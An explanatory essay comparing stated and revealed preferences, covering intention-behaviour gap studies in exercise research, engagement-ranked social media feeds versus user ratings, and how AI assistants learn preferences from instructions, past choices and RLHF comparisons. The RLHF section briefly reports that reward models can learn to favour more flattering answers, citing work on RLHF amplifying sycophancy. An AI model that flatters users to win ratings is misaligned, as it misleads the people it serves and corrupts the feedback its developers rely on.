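By the late 1960s psychologists had published at least 45 comparisons of attitudes with behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed this research in 1969 and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many of the studies had paired a general attitude with a single act, such as people's opinion of labour unions with their attendance at union meetings. Eight later studies measured both people's general attitudes and their attitudes towards a specific behaviour. The general attitudes correlated with the behaviour at only 0.13, compared with 0.54 for attitudes towards the behaviour itself.

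Psychologists try to ask about the same act they will measure, and many ask directly about intentions. In a typical questionnaire, a person rates how strongly she agrees with a statement such as "I intend to exercise at least five times a week." Weeks or months later, the researchers ask her what she did or check a record of it.

Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, describe two ways of measuring the intention-behaviour gap from such data. One squares the correlation to get the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions explain, and treats the rest as the gap. The other is the share of people with an intention who don't carry it out.

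These measures can give very different figures for the same people. In the coffee grinder example, 70 of 100 people acted as they had said they would. The correlation between answers and purchases is 0.46, so the answers leave 79 percent of the variation in purchases unexplained. Of the 60 people who said they would buy the grinder, 25 did not, which is a gap of 42 percent by the second measure.

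Intentions and behaviour can also be highly correlated when people do much less than they intend. If three people intend to exercise two, four and six times a week but exercise one, two and three times, the correlation is perfect even though each person does half of what they intended.

The best-known estimate comes from Paschal Sheeran, who in 2002 combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that he found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour. Intentions therefore explained about 28 percent of the variation in behaviour. This does not mean that only 28 percent of people did what they intended.

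### What happens when intentions change

The correlation between intention and behaviour can overstate how much strengthening people's intentions would change what they do. A woman who has run for years probably intends to run next week and probably will. She also has the shoes, a familiar route and friends who expect her. A health campaign might persuade her neighbour to form an equally strong intention, but it would not give him any of those things. Some of the correlation comes from these advantages rather than from the intention.

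To separate the two, researchers have to change some people's intentions and not others'. Thomas Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments of this kind in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). Each had randomly given some participants a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages in standard deviations. On average, the treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36. If the standard deviation of weekly exercise were 100 minutes, a *d* of 0.36 would be a difference of 36 minutes a week.

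If intentions affected behaviour as strongly as Sheeran's correlation suggests, a change of 0.66 in intentions would change behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. Psychologists nonetheless often cite this result as evidence that correlations exaggerate the effect of intentions.

*Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) makes the difference look larger by comparing correlations of 0.08 to 0.18 from experiments with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 from other studies. The 0.18 is a *d* of 0.36 converted into a correlation, and it measures the link between the *treatment* and behaviour. The treatments changed intentions by a *d* of only 0.66, so that correlation would be no higher than about 0.31 even if behaviour had changed as much as intentions did.

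The agreement between 0.35 and 0.36 does not prove that the correlation accurately estimates the causal effect either. A treatment may also have taught people how to exercise or made them more confident, in which case the change in their intentions caused only part of the change in their behaviour. On the other hand, Webb and Sheeran only included treatments that had significantly changed intentions. Some of these probably reached significance partly by luck, which would make the average change in intentions look too large and its effect on behaviour look too small.

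The evidence on exercise suggests that the correlation between intentions and behaviour somewhat overstates how much behaviour changes when intentions change. Conner and Norman report that intentions explain 18 to 20 percent of the variation in physical activity, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 to 0.45. Ryan Rhodes and a colleague found in 2012 that experiments on physical activity had changed intentions by *d* = 0.45 and behaviour by *d* = 0.15. Given the correlation, the expected change in behaviour was about *d* = 0.19 or 0.20.

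As with ethical purchases, people's own reports of what they did can hide part of the gap between intention and behaviour. According to Conner and Norman, intentions and people's sense of control over their behaviour together explained 26 percent of the variation in physical activity when people reported it themselves, but only 12 percent when researchers measured it objectively.

### Four groups of people

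*How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants. It grouped people by whether they intended to exercise as much as public health guidelines recommend, and by whether they did. This grouping shows which people act against their intentions, which correlations do not. Jekauc and colleagues note that Feil and colleagues updated this work in 2023, with 25 samples and 29,600 participants.

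| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise and did | 42% | 38.7% |
| Intended to exercise and did not | 36% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to exercise and did not | 21% | 26.0% |
| Did not intend to exercise but did | 2% | 4.2% |

Each percentage in the table is a share of all participants, including those who never meant to exercise. (The columns add up to slightly more than 100, probably because the researchers estimated each share separately.) The intention-behaviour gap, by contrast, is a share of the people who intended to exercise:

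36 ÷ (36 + 42) = 46%

Nearly half of the people who intended to exercise enough failed to do so, and this group made up about a third of all participants. The 2013 abstract gives the gap as 46 percent in its results and 48 percent in a closing statement, but the published shares support 46. The 2023 analysis reports a gap of 47.6 percent, although its shares also imply 46.

Most of the mismatch comes from people who intended to exercise and didn't. In the 2013 data, they made up 36 percent of all participants, out of the 38 percent who acted against their stated intention. In the 2023 data, the figures were 33 and 37 percent. This is partly because far more people intended to exercise than did not intend to, but those who intended to were also less likely to do what they had said. In the 2013 data, 46 percent of them did not exercise, whereas only about 9 percent of those without the intention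 exercised anyway. A "no" therefore predicted behavior much better than a "yes", as it did for the Thai dental plan.

Sheeran found the same imbalance across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. A median of 47 percent of people with a positive intention failed to act, compared with 7 percent of people without one who acted anyway. The failure rate among people with a positive intention ranged from 26 to 57 percent.

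In the terms used for the grinder, 78 percent of the 2013 participants said they would exercise and 44 percent did, a ratio of about 1.8. However, sorting people into successes and failures hides how far each person fell short. Someone who plans five sessions and manages four may count as a failure, just like someone who manages none.

### Why people don't follow through

Many people change their minds, and intentions that change predict behaviour less well than stable ones. In one study, students said twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation, and afterwards reported how much they had studied. The correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.58 among students whose intentions had stayed fairly stable and 0.08 among the others. Conner and Norman report a similar difference across seven studies of exercise, with correlations of 0.60 for stable intentions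 and 0.27 for unstable ones.

Intentions to exercise can change from one day to the next. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which 71 percent of the variation in daily intentions came from changes within the same person, and the rest from lasting differences between people. Someone may therefore answer a single questionnaire on a day when they intend to exercise more than usual. Intentions also predict behaviour less well over longer periods. In one reanalysis of research on condom use, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 after a month and 0.12 after a year.

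Some of the gap that researchers measure arises because people change their intentions, rather than fail to act on them. If a woman says in January that she will run, but decides in February that she prefers to watch television, she no longer intends to run. This may be a sensible change of plan or a lapse of self-control. Researchers who have only a questionnaire from January and a record of her running in March cannot tell which.

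Stable intentions may also predict behaviour well because people who have them lead more settled lives. Experiments on competing goals avoid this problem. When researchers led participants to give exercise priority over their other goals, intentions predicted exercise better, including on objective measures. Consistent with this, *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) concludes that the stability of intentions and conflict between goals both affect whether people follow through.

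Habit is another cause. A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers with little thought, such as cycling to work every morning or switching on the television after dinner. It can help people carry out an intention or get in the way. In *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) pooled 267 studies and found that habit and intention each predicted behaviour independently of the other. Habit mattered more for simple actions that people had many opportunities to repeat.

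Theories of habit also imply that intentions should matter less for such actions, but Hagger and colleagues found no such pattern. Sheeran and Webb suggest this may be because experience has two opposite effects. A beginner who has been to the gym a few times knows what it involves, so her intention to return is more realistic than that of someone who has never been. After years of going every Tuesday, she goes without deciding to, and her intention does little to help predict whether she will go. Averaging beginners and regulars together could hide both effects.

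People who fail to do what they intended often say they forgot. In a laboratory study that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 percent of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent forgot when the researchers divided their attention. Forgetting is a plausible reason for missing a pill, but it is less likely to explain why someone fails for months to exercise several times a week, since that person has many chances to remember.

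Finally, people cannot always do what they intend. A gym may close, a child may fall ill, and someone who eats less and exercises more may still not lose weight. Researchers can rarely measure how much control people really have, so they usually ask them how much they feel they have. Across 36 tests that Conner and Norman cite, the same difference in intention went with about a 30 percent larger difference in behaviour among people who felt they had high control than among those who felt they had little. But many studies found no such effect, perhaps because people misjudge how hard a behaviour will be.

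### If-then plans

If people forget or miss their chance, a more detailed plan might help. Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention, often in the form "if it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go to the gym". Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, argues that with such a plan the situation prompts the action. Leaving work on Monday reminds the person of the gym, and she doesn't have to decide again whether to go. The shopper who worked out how to reach each organic shop after work had made this kind of plan for herself.

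In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans increased people's success in reaching their goals by *d* = 0.65. Webb and Sheeran found a much smaller effect, 0.36, for treatments that strengthened intentions. This suggests that people who already want to act may gain more from deciding when and where to act than from further persuasion, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different behaviours and participants.

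The results for exercise are more modest. *Eliminating Hypothetical Bias in a Physical Activity Context* (Burgess, 2006) describes a study of inactive women who made if-then plans for an eight-week period. Their intentions predicted whether they exercised twice a week, but not whether they exercised three or more times. If-then plans also do little for people who don't much want to reach the goal, and they fail if the expected opportunity never comes.

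It is also unclear how the plans work. In a 2009 experiment by Icek Ajzen and others, people who explicitly committed to returning a short survey were as likely to do so as people who planned when and where they would complete it. People who did both were no more likely to return it. For a single easy task, then, some of the benefit of planning may come from having made a promise.

### When the question changes the behaviour

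Asking people about a behaviour can change it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In one experiment, researchers asked some students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26 percent of them reported exercising, compared with 14 percent of students who had not answered the question.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.24. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviours, and among students. The true average could be lower, since unpublished studies may have found smaller effects. The exercise result also relies on students' own reports, so the question may have led some of them to exaggerate how much they exercised rather than to exercise more.

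Nobody knows why the effect occurs. The question may bring people's existing attitudes to mind, make them uncomfortable about not living up to their standards, or make the behaviour seem more likely by leading them to imagine it. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations. They cite an experiment in which questions made people with negative attitudes *less* likely to act, which fits the first explanation best.

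The effect matters for forecasting because nearly all intention research follows the people who answered the questionnaire. If the exercise result is accurate, a health official who surveyed a few hundred students and followed them up would find that 26 percent exercised. As a forecast for the university's other students, who had never seen the survey, that figure would be nearly twice the true rate. However, the study of the Thai dental plan found no sign of the effect.

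### Attitudes in hypothetical and real votes

Most intention research asks about things people really could do, such as exercising next month. People can therefore state an intention without hypothetical bias and still not act on it. Burgess measured both problems in one experiment with 168 students at a Canadian university. She asked one group whether they would intend to use a free pass to a fitness class within a month if they had one. A second group answered the same question knowing that a pass was in the envelope attached to their questionnaire. A third group answered hypothetically after reading a script similar to a cheap talk script. Everyone then received a pass.

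In the hypothetical group, 87 percent said they would use the pass, compared with 74 percent of those who knew they had one. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). A month later, the fitness centre had collected no passes. Two weeks after that, 10 of the 168 students said they had used theirs, including 2 of the 57 who had known about the pass when they answered.

The centre's count may be wrong, since at least 12 other students said they had given their pass to a friend. But hypothetical bias explains only a small part of the gap even when use is measured by the students' own reports. Making the offer real lowered stated intentions by about 13 percentage points, and intentions under the real offer still exceeded reported use by about 70 points. Saying yes committed students to nothing in either case, because the pass was free and they could decide later.

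Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004), in *Explaining the discrepancy between intentions and actions*, tested whether people's attitudes cause hypothetical bias. They had 160 students vote on whether to contribute $8 to a scholarship fund, with some votes hypothetical and some with real money. As usual, more students voted yes when the money was hypothetical.

The researchers first tested an explanation that the psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed in 1963 for LaPiere's results. Campbell argued that refusing "members of the Chinese race" by letter was easier than turning away a couple in person. A strongly prejudiced owner would do both, and an unprejudiced owner would do neither. A mildly prejudiced owner would refuse only by letter, and both of his responses would reflect the same attitude. If this explanation also applied to the scholarship fund, students who said yes to the hypothetical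 contribution and no to the real one should have been only mildly in favour of contributing. But their attitudes were no less favourable than those of students who agreed both times.

Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal found support for a different explanation. Students held more favourable beliefs and attitudes about contributing when the vote was hypothetical than when it was real. A student with nothing to pay might think mainly of the people the scholarships would help, while one about to lose $8 might also think of what else she could buy. When the researchers added a version of the cheap talk script, beliefs, attitudes and intentions came to match those in the real vote, and the bias disappeared. The students' answers also predicted real payments more accurately.

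This is good evidence that attitudes and votes shift together, but weaker evidence that the attitudes cause the votes. A script that tells people to answer as if they had to pay could lower both without one causing the other. Burgess also measured attitudes and found no significant difference between her three groups, although with fewer than 60 students in each she could have missed a modest one. Campbell's idea still has some support. Later researchers ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty and used a single underlying attitude to predict, with some success, which of them a person would perform.

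The explanation that Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal favour could also apply to LaPiere's hotels. A letter about an entire ethnic group may have made the owner think of a stereotype, whereas the couple at the desk were two paying guests. LaPiere did not ask anyone what they were thinking either time, so his results fit this explanation and Campbell's equally well.

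## Social media feeds: ranking by clicks or by what users say they want

Social media companies record every post a user likes, answers or lingers on, usually without asking what she wanted to see. Most large platforms use these records to choose what she sees next, a method called engagement ranking. This method treats her behaviour as a revealed preference, so if she replies to a post about an election, she gets more posts like it.

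Twitter, now called X, published its ranking formula in 2023. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains, the system estimates the probability that a user will take each of several actions, such as liking a post, replying to it or watching its video. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and ranks posts by the sum. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like apparently counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets.

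Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it. For a post that insults her political party, both chances are 2 percent. If a like counts as half a retweet and a reply counts as 27 retweets, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27 = 0.08, and the insult scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.55. The insult ranks far higher, even if her reply would be a complaint.

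PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released newer code in January 2026. xAI's *X Algorithm* explains that in this version, a neural network adapted from the Grok language model makes the predictions, but the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

Engagement ranking increases use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users largely chronological feeds. Over three months, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Twitter had also kept some users on a chronological feed, and they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

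### Twitter users rate two feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an early, large comparison of what a feed selects with what its users say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten posts from their engagement-ranked feed before the users could see them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Any difference between the two sets would show what the ranking added to users' own choice of accounts.

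Participants rated both sets in random order. For each post, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side. Participants completed 1,730 surveys in total, and some took part more than once. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

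| | Chronological | Engagement ranking | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such posts: all posts (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts: political posts (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

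The engagement-ranked posts also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Readers reported more anger but also slightly more happiness, so the ranking seems to have favoured posts that provoked any strong feeling.

The satisfaction scores give only limited support to the idea that engagement ranking shows people what they don't want. A score of 1 means yes, 0 means indifferent and −1 means no. Overall, users preferred the engagement-ranked posts by a margin equivalent to 2 posts in 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". For political posts, the preference was reversed, by the equivalent of about 5 in 100. Both differences are statistically significant, but small. The contrast between the ranking's large effect on use and its small effect on how much people said they wanted the posts needs explaining.

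The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every post, whereas someone scrolling through a feed skips many.

### Ranking the same posts by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each user. They took the roughly twenty posts the user had rated, put those marked "yes" first, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and fewer partisan or hostile posts, than the feed ranked by engagement.

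Nearly all of the improvement, however, came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more political content they already agree with. Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced users' exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, not just on impulse.

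This part of the study was exploratory and drew on a very limited choice of posts. Users might have welcomed polite posts from opponents, but few may have been available, since engagement ranking had selected about half of the pool. The tie-breaking rule also mattered. An average score of about 0.5 means that at least half of the ratings were "yes", so a typical user had roughly enough "yes" posts to fill the feed, or more. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed contained far fewer hostile posts and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. Much of the lopsidedness may therefore come from a question too coarse to separate posts people mildly liked from those they valued.

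### An impulsive and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) suggest how use of a platform can rise without a matching rise in satisfaction. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest hoped the host would take it away. They model a user as having an impulsive self, which reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, whose judgement they treat as the user's real preference.

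Suppose a user's reflective self wants ten posts on average. Each is worth 2 units to her and takes time that she could have used to gain 1 unit elsewhere, so she gains 10 units in all. Any further post is worth nothing and costs her 1 unit of time. But whenever a post appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. If *p* is the probability that a post has this appeal, she sees *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted posts on average:

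Posts seen = 10 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = 10 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

| Feed | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive appeal (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong appeal (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Stronger appeal (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Holds her reflective interest longer (*p* = 0) | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

In the last two rows she sees 19 posts, so a company that measures only the length of her visit cannot distinguish the two feeds, even though she gains 1 unit from one and 19 from the other. If *p* rose to 0.95, she would see 19 unwanted posts and lose 9 units. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so she would stop using it. A company that kept making its posts more tempting would therefore see use climb steadily and then collapse.

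Tempting posts are not always bad for the user. If the most tempting posts were also more enjoyable, so that each wanted post was worth 2 + *p* units, her benefit would rise from 10 units at *p* = 0 to nearly 15 at about *p* = 0.68, and then fall. The company in the model goes wrong without being greedy. It is trying to make users happy but treats use as a measure of happiness.

The model's weakest assumption is that the reflective self is always right. A user may say she wants fewer jokes and more foreign news, but be wrong about which would do her more good after a long day at work. The model shows how people can use a feed more without benefiting more, but not how often this happens.

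### Feeds that people design

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had young Americans design news feeds. They first surveyed people aged 18 to 24 and compared the news they said they wanted with the posts they engaged with in a mock feed. Many said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. By the study's measure, 34 of 38 eligible people showed a gap between their stated preferences and their engagement. The researchers interviewed only people with this gap, and the final sample was 20 people.

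Each of the 20 participants arranged a feed for an invented person. They prioritised accuracy and diversity, but also included entertaining posts that suited the person. They rated the resulting feeds as more satisfying and higher in quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement.

Kim and colleagues used an invented person to reduce social desirability bias, but people may choose more worthwhile material for someone else than they would read themselves. Participants may also have favoured feeds they had just made, and nobody had to use one for a week. The study is more informative about what young adults think a good feed should contain than about whether they would keep reading it.

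How researchers ask about preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others specified it by hand in a structured format. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, and 29 percent preferred the baseline. Feeds that people specified by hand showed no statistically significant improvement over the baseline.

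### How rank produces clicks

Users can click only on what they see, and they are more likely to click on what they see first. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured this with 585 American Reddit users. Each participant looked at three ten-post screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and picked one to three posts they would like to read. The researchers rotated the order so that the same post appeared in different positions for different people.

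Participants picked the top post about 36 percent of the time and each post in the lower half about 23 percent of the time. After adjusting for other factors, Chan and colleagues estimated that moving a post from the top to the lower half cut its odds of being picked by about 40 percent. Only 5 percent of participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position also had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants thought a post was.

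Suppose a feed places one of two equally good posts at the top and the other in the lower half. Of 1,000 viewers, about 360 will pick the first and 230 the second. A system that treats those clicks as preferences will score the first post higher and keep it at the top, where it will get more clicks. The system's ranking then partly produces the behaviour it learns from. Chan and colleagues suggest shuffling the top posts, which would make clicks depend less on position.

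These choices were hypothetical, because participants picked posts from a picture and never opened them. But *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports that a post's position strongly affected real likes and reposts in a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky. That evidence is observational, so readers might have liked the higher posts most wherever they appeared.

Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and that users may write more of the kinds of posts it ranks highly. Over time, both effects would make a chronological feed look more like an engagement-ranked one, so the audit may have understated the ranking's influence.

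### The case for behavioural data

Clicks are abundant, but few people answer surveys, so a platform must train a model on a small number of answers to predict everyone else's. At the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between such predictions and people's actual answers, meaning the predictions explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Asking "Does this post make you angry?" can also give quite different results from asking whether it would make *people* angry. On five-point scales, most answers are a 4 or a 5.

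Answers can also be aspirational. Someone who wants to be well informed may sincerely ask for more foreign news and then scroll past it. Few users choose the alternatives available to them. Between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to keep the default, as they did with retirement savings plans. When Meta let users choose to hide the like counts on posts, 0.72 percent did. When it hid them by default, 35 percent left them hidden.

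Behaviour over a longer period may be more informative than behaviour over a few days. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality measures from some users' ranking. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Either company could have drawn the wrong conclusion if it had stopped its experiment after a month.

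### Do satisfied users come back?

Platforms have begun to test whether adding survey answers to a ranking affects retention, meaning whether users return. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers about how well a video matched the viewer's interests. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking of Facebook's short videos raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. The higher ratings are partly to be expected, since Meta trained the model to predict such answers.

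Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three survey questions on a large video platform: whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Without survey answers, a model correctly predicted 78 percent of the time whether people would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 percent, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

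This fits the finding that attitudes towards a specific behaviour predict it better than general attitudes do. But it also means that knowing whether people thought a video was worth their time barely improved the forecast of whether they would return. In the two-selves model, a user comes back whether she gains 1 unit or 19, so her return shows only that she expects some benefit. It may not even show that, because people also open apps out of habit.

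Bakhshi and colleagues then ran a 14-day test in which the platform's ranking also used predictions of how users would answer when asked about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error almost as large, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent. This suggests that the platform could reduce complaints without losing visits, at least for two weeks. The researchers say the test does not establish any longer-term benefit to users.

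In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment on rankings based on what researchers thought would be good for society. They used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants either kept their usual ranking or received one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, added reliable news or showed posts that challenged political stereotypes. On average, the alternatives cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking evidently did not maximize desktop use.

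The alternative rankings also slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, but users reported slightly worse experiences. Considered individually, only two of the rankings clearly reduced this hostility. One of them added news to the feed, and it made users' reported experiences significantly worse. A feed ranked only by users' ratings might therefore have dropped the news that made them less hostile.

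## AI assistants: written instructions, past choices and ratings

An AI assistant writes a new answer to each request, so its developer needs more than a record of clicks on existing posts. Developers learn what people want from three main kinds of data. People describe what they want, for example by writing on a settings page that they prefer short answers. They make choices that an assistant can imitate, for example by picking a flight like the ones someone has booked before. They also judge the assistant's answers by scoring them, pressing a thumbs-up button or picking the better of two.

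A description is evidence of a stated preference and a past booking is evidence of a revealed one, but a rating fits neither category well. Someone who picks answer A over answer B has made a choice, so some researchers call the result a revealed preference. But she usually pays nothing and doesn't have to rely on the answer she picked. In this she resembles the Reddit users who chose posts from a screenshot. Unlike someone describing her tastes in general, however, she is comparing two actual answers.

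### How comparisons train a reward model

Ratings have a large influence because developers use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual method. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

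P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. If A leads by 1 and the rater picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If she picks B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

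The assistant then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human comparisons can therefore shape millions of answers that no person has rated. But a comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. It may have been more accurate, longer or more flattering, and the reward model can learn to score any of these qualities highly.

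### Thirteen gambles and a written instruction

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people communicate their preferences better through instructions or through choices. In an online experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions and could look back at their choices while writing.

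Next, the participants chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents. Two agents, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices. One had seen the participant's 13 earlier choices, and the other had seen only the instructions. Each participant's bonus came from one lottery in one of four sets of choices, picked at random. AI agents had made the choices in three of these sets, so participants had a financial reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

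| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The 3-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger compared with how much each improved on the 65 percent that an agent could get right with no information about the person. The choices added 9 points and the instructions 6. Just two choices did as well as the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices helped the agent less, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

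The instructions might have done worse because words cannot convey a taste for risk precisely, or because the participants left out useful information. To find out, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, following the directions the participants had received. An agent using these instructions did about as well as one using the choices themselves, so words could convey the information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Participants more often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude more often used "expected" and "value", referring to the average payout of a lottery.

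This shows that the problem lay in what people wrote, but not that they knew their preferences and failed to express them. Claude may have found patterns in the choices that the participants had not noticed. The improvement also depended on which model wrote the instructions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the participants' own, but it was right 74 percent of the time when it used Claude's instructions to make predictions.

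Choices had no significant advantage for people who never showed the inconsistencies associated with the Allais paradox. The advantage grew with the number of these inconsistencies and was about 6 points larger for people who showed all four that the experiment could detect. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

Participants also decided which of the two agents would choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the one that later did better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two. Some of this failure was unavoidable. With 13 questions, a single lucky prediction can determine which agent does better for a particular person, and she couldn't foresee that however well she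 knew herself.

An assistant may receive both kinds of information, and they may conflict. The two Claude agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions. When the researchers gave Claude both the choices and the instructions, its answer matched the instructions in 67 percent of these cases. Each question had two answers, so one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The overall scores imply that the choices led to the right answer in about 56 percent of the conflicts, so Claude relied too much on the instructions. GPT-5.4's answer matched the instructions about half the time.

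The experiment measures how well people can describe preferences they have just acted on. It doesn't measure hypothetical bias, because money depended on both the instructions and the choices. Lotteries also make the comparison unusually simple, since participants had little reason to feel ashamed of their choices and predicting the next choice was a reasonable standard of success. That standard may not suit a woman who wants help saving for retirement, because an agent that predicted her spending perfectly would repeat the behaviour she wants to change. Her instructions would at least mention the goal. Moral choices raise the same difficulty, as they did for the people who kept money when doing so meant pain for someone else.

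### What readers say they like

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared survey answers with past choices as ways to predict taste in literature. Sixty people answered a survey about their reading habits and favourite genres, then picked the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs, with each passage about 150 words long. A reward model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8 percent of the remaining ones correctly. The best method that used survey answers was trained on other readers' answers and choices, and it predicted a new reader's choices correctly about 63 percent of the time.

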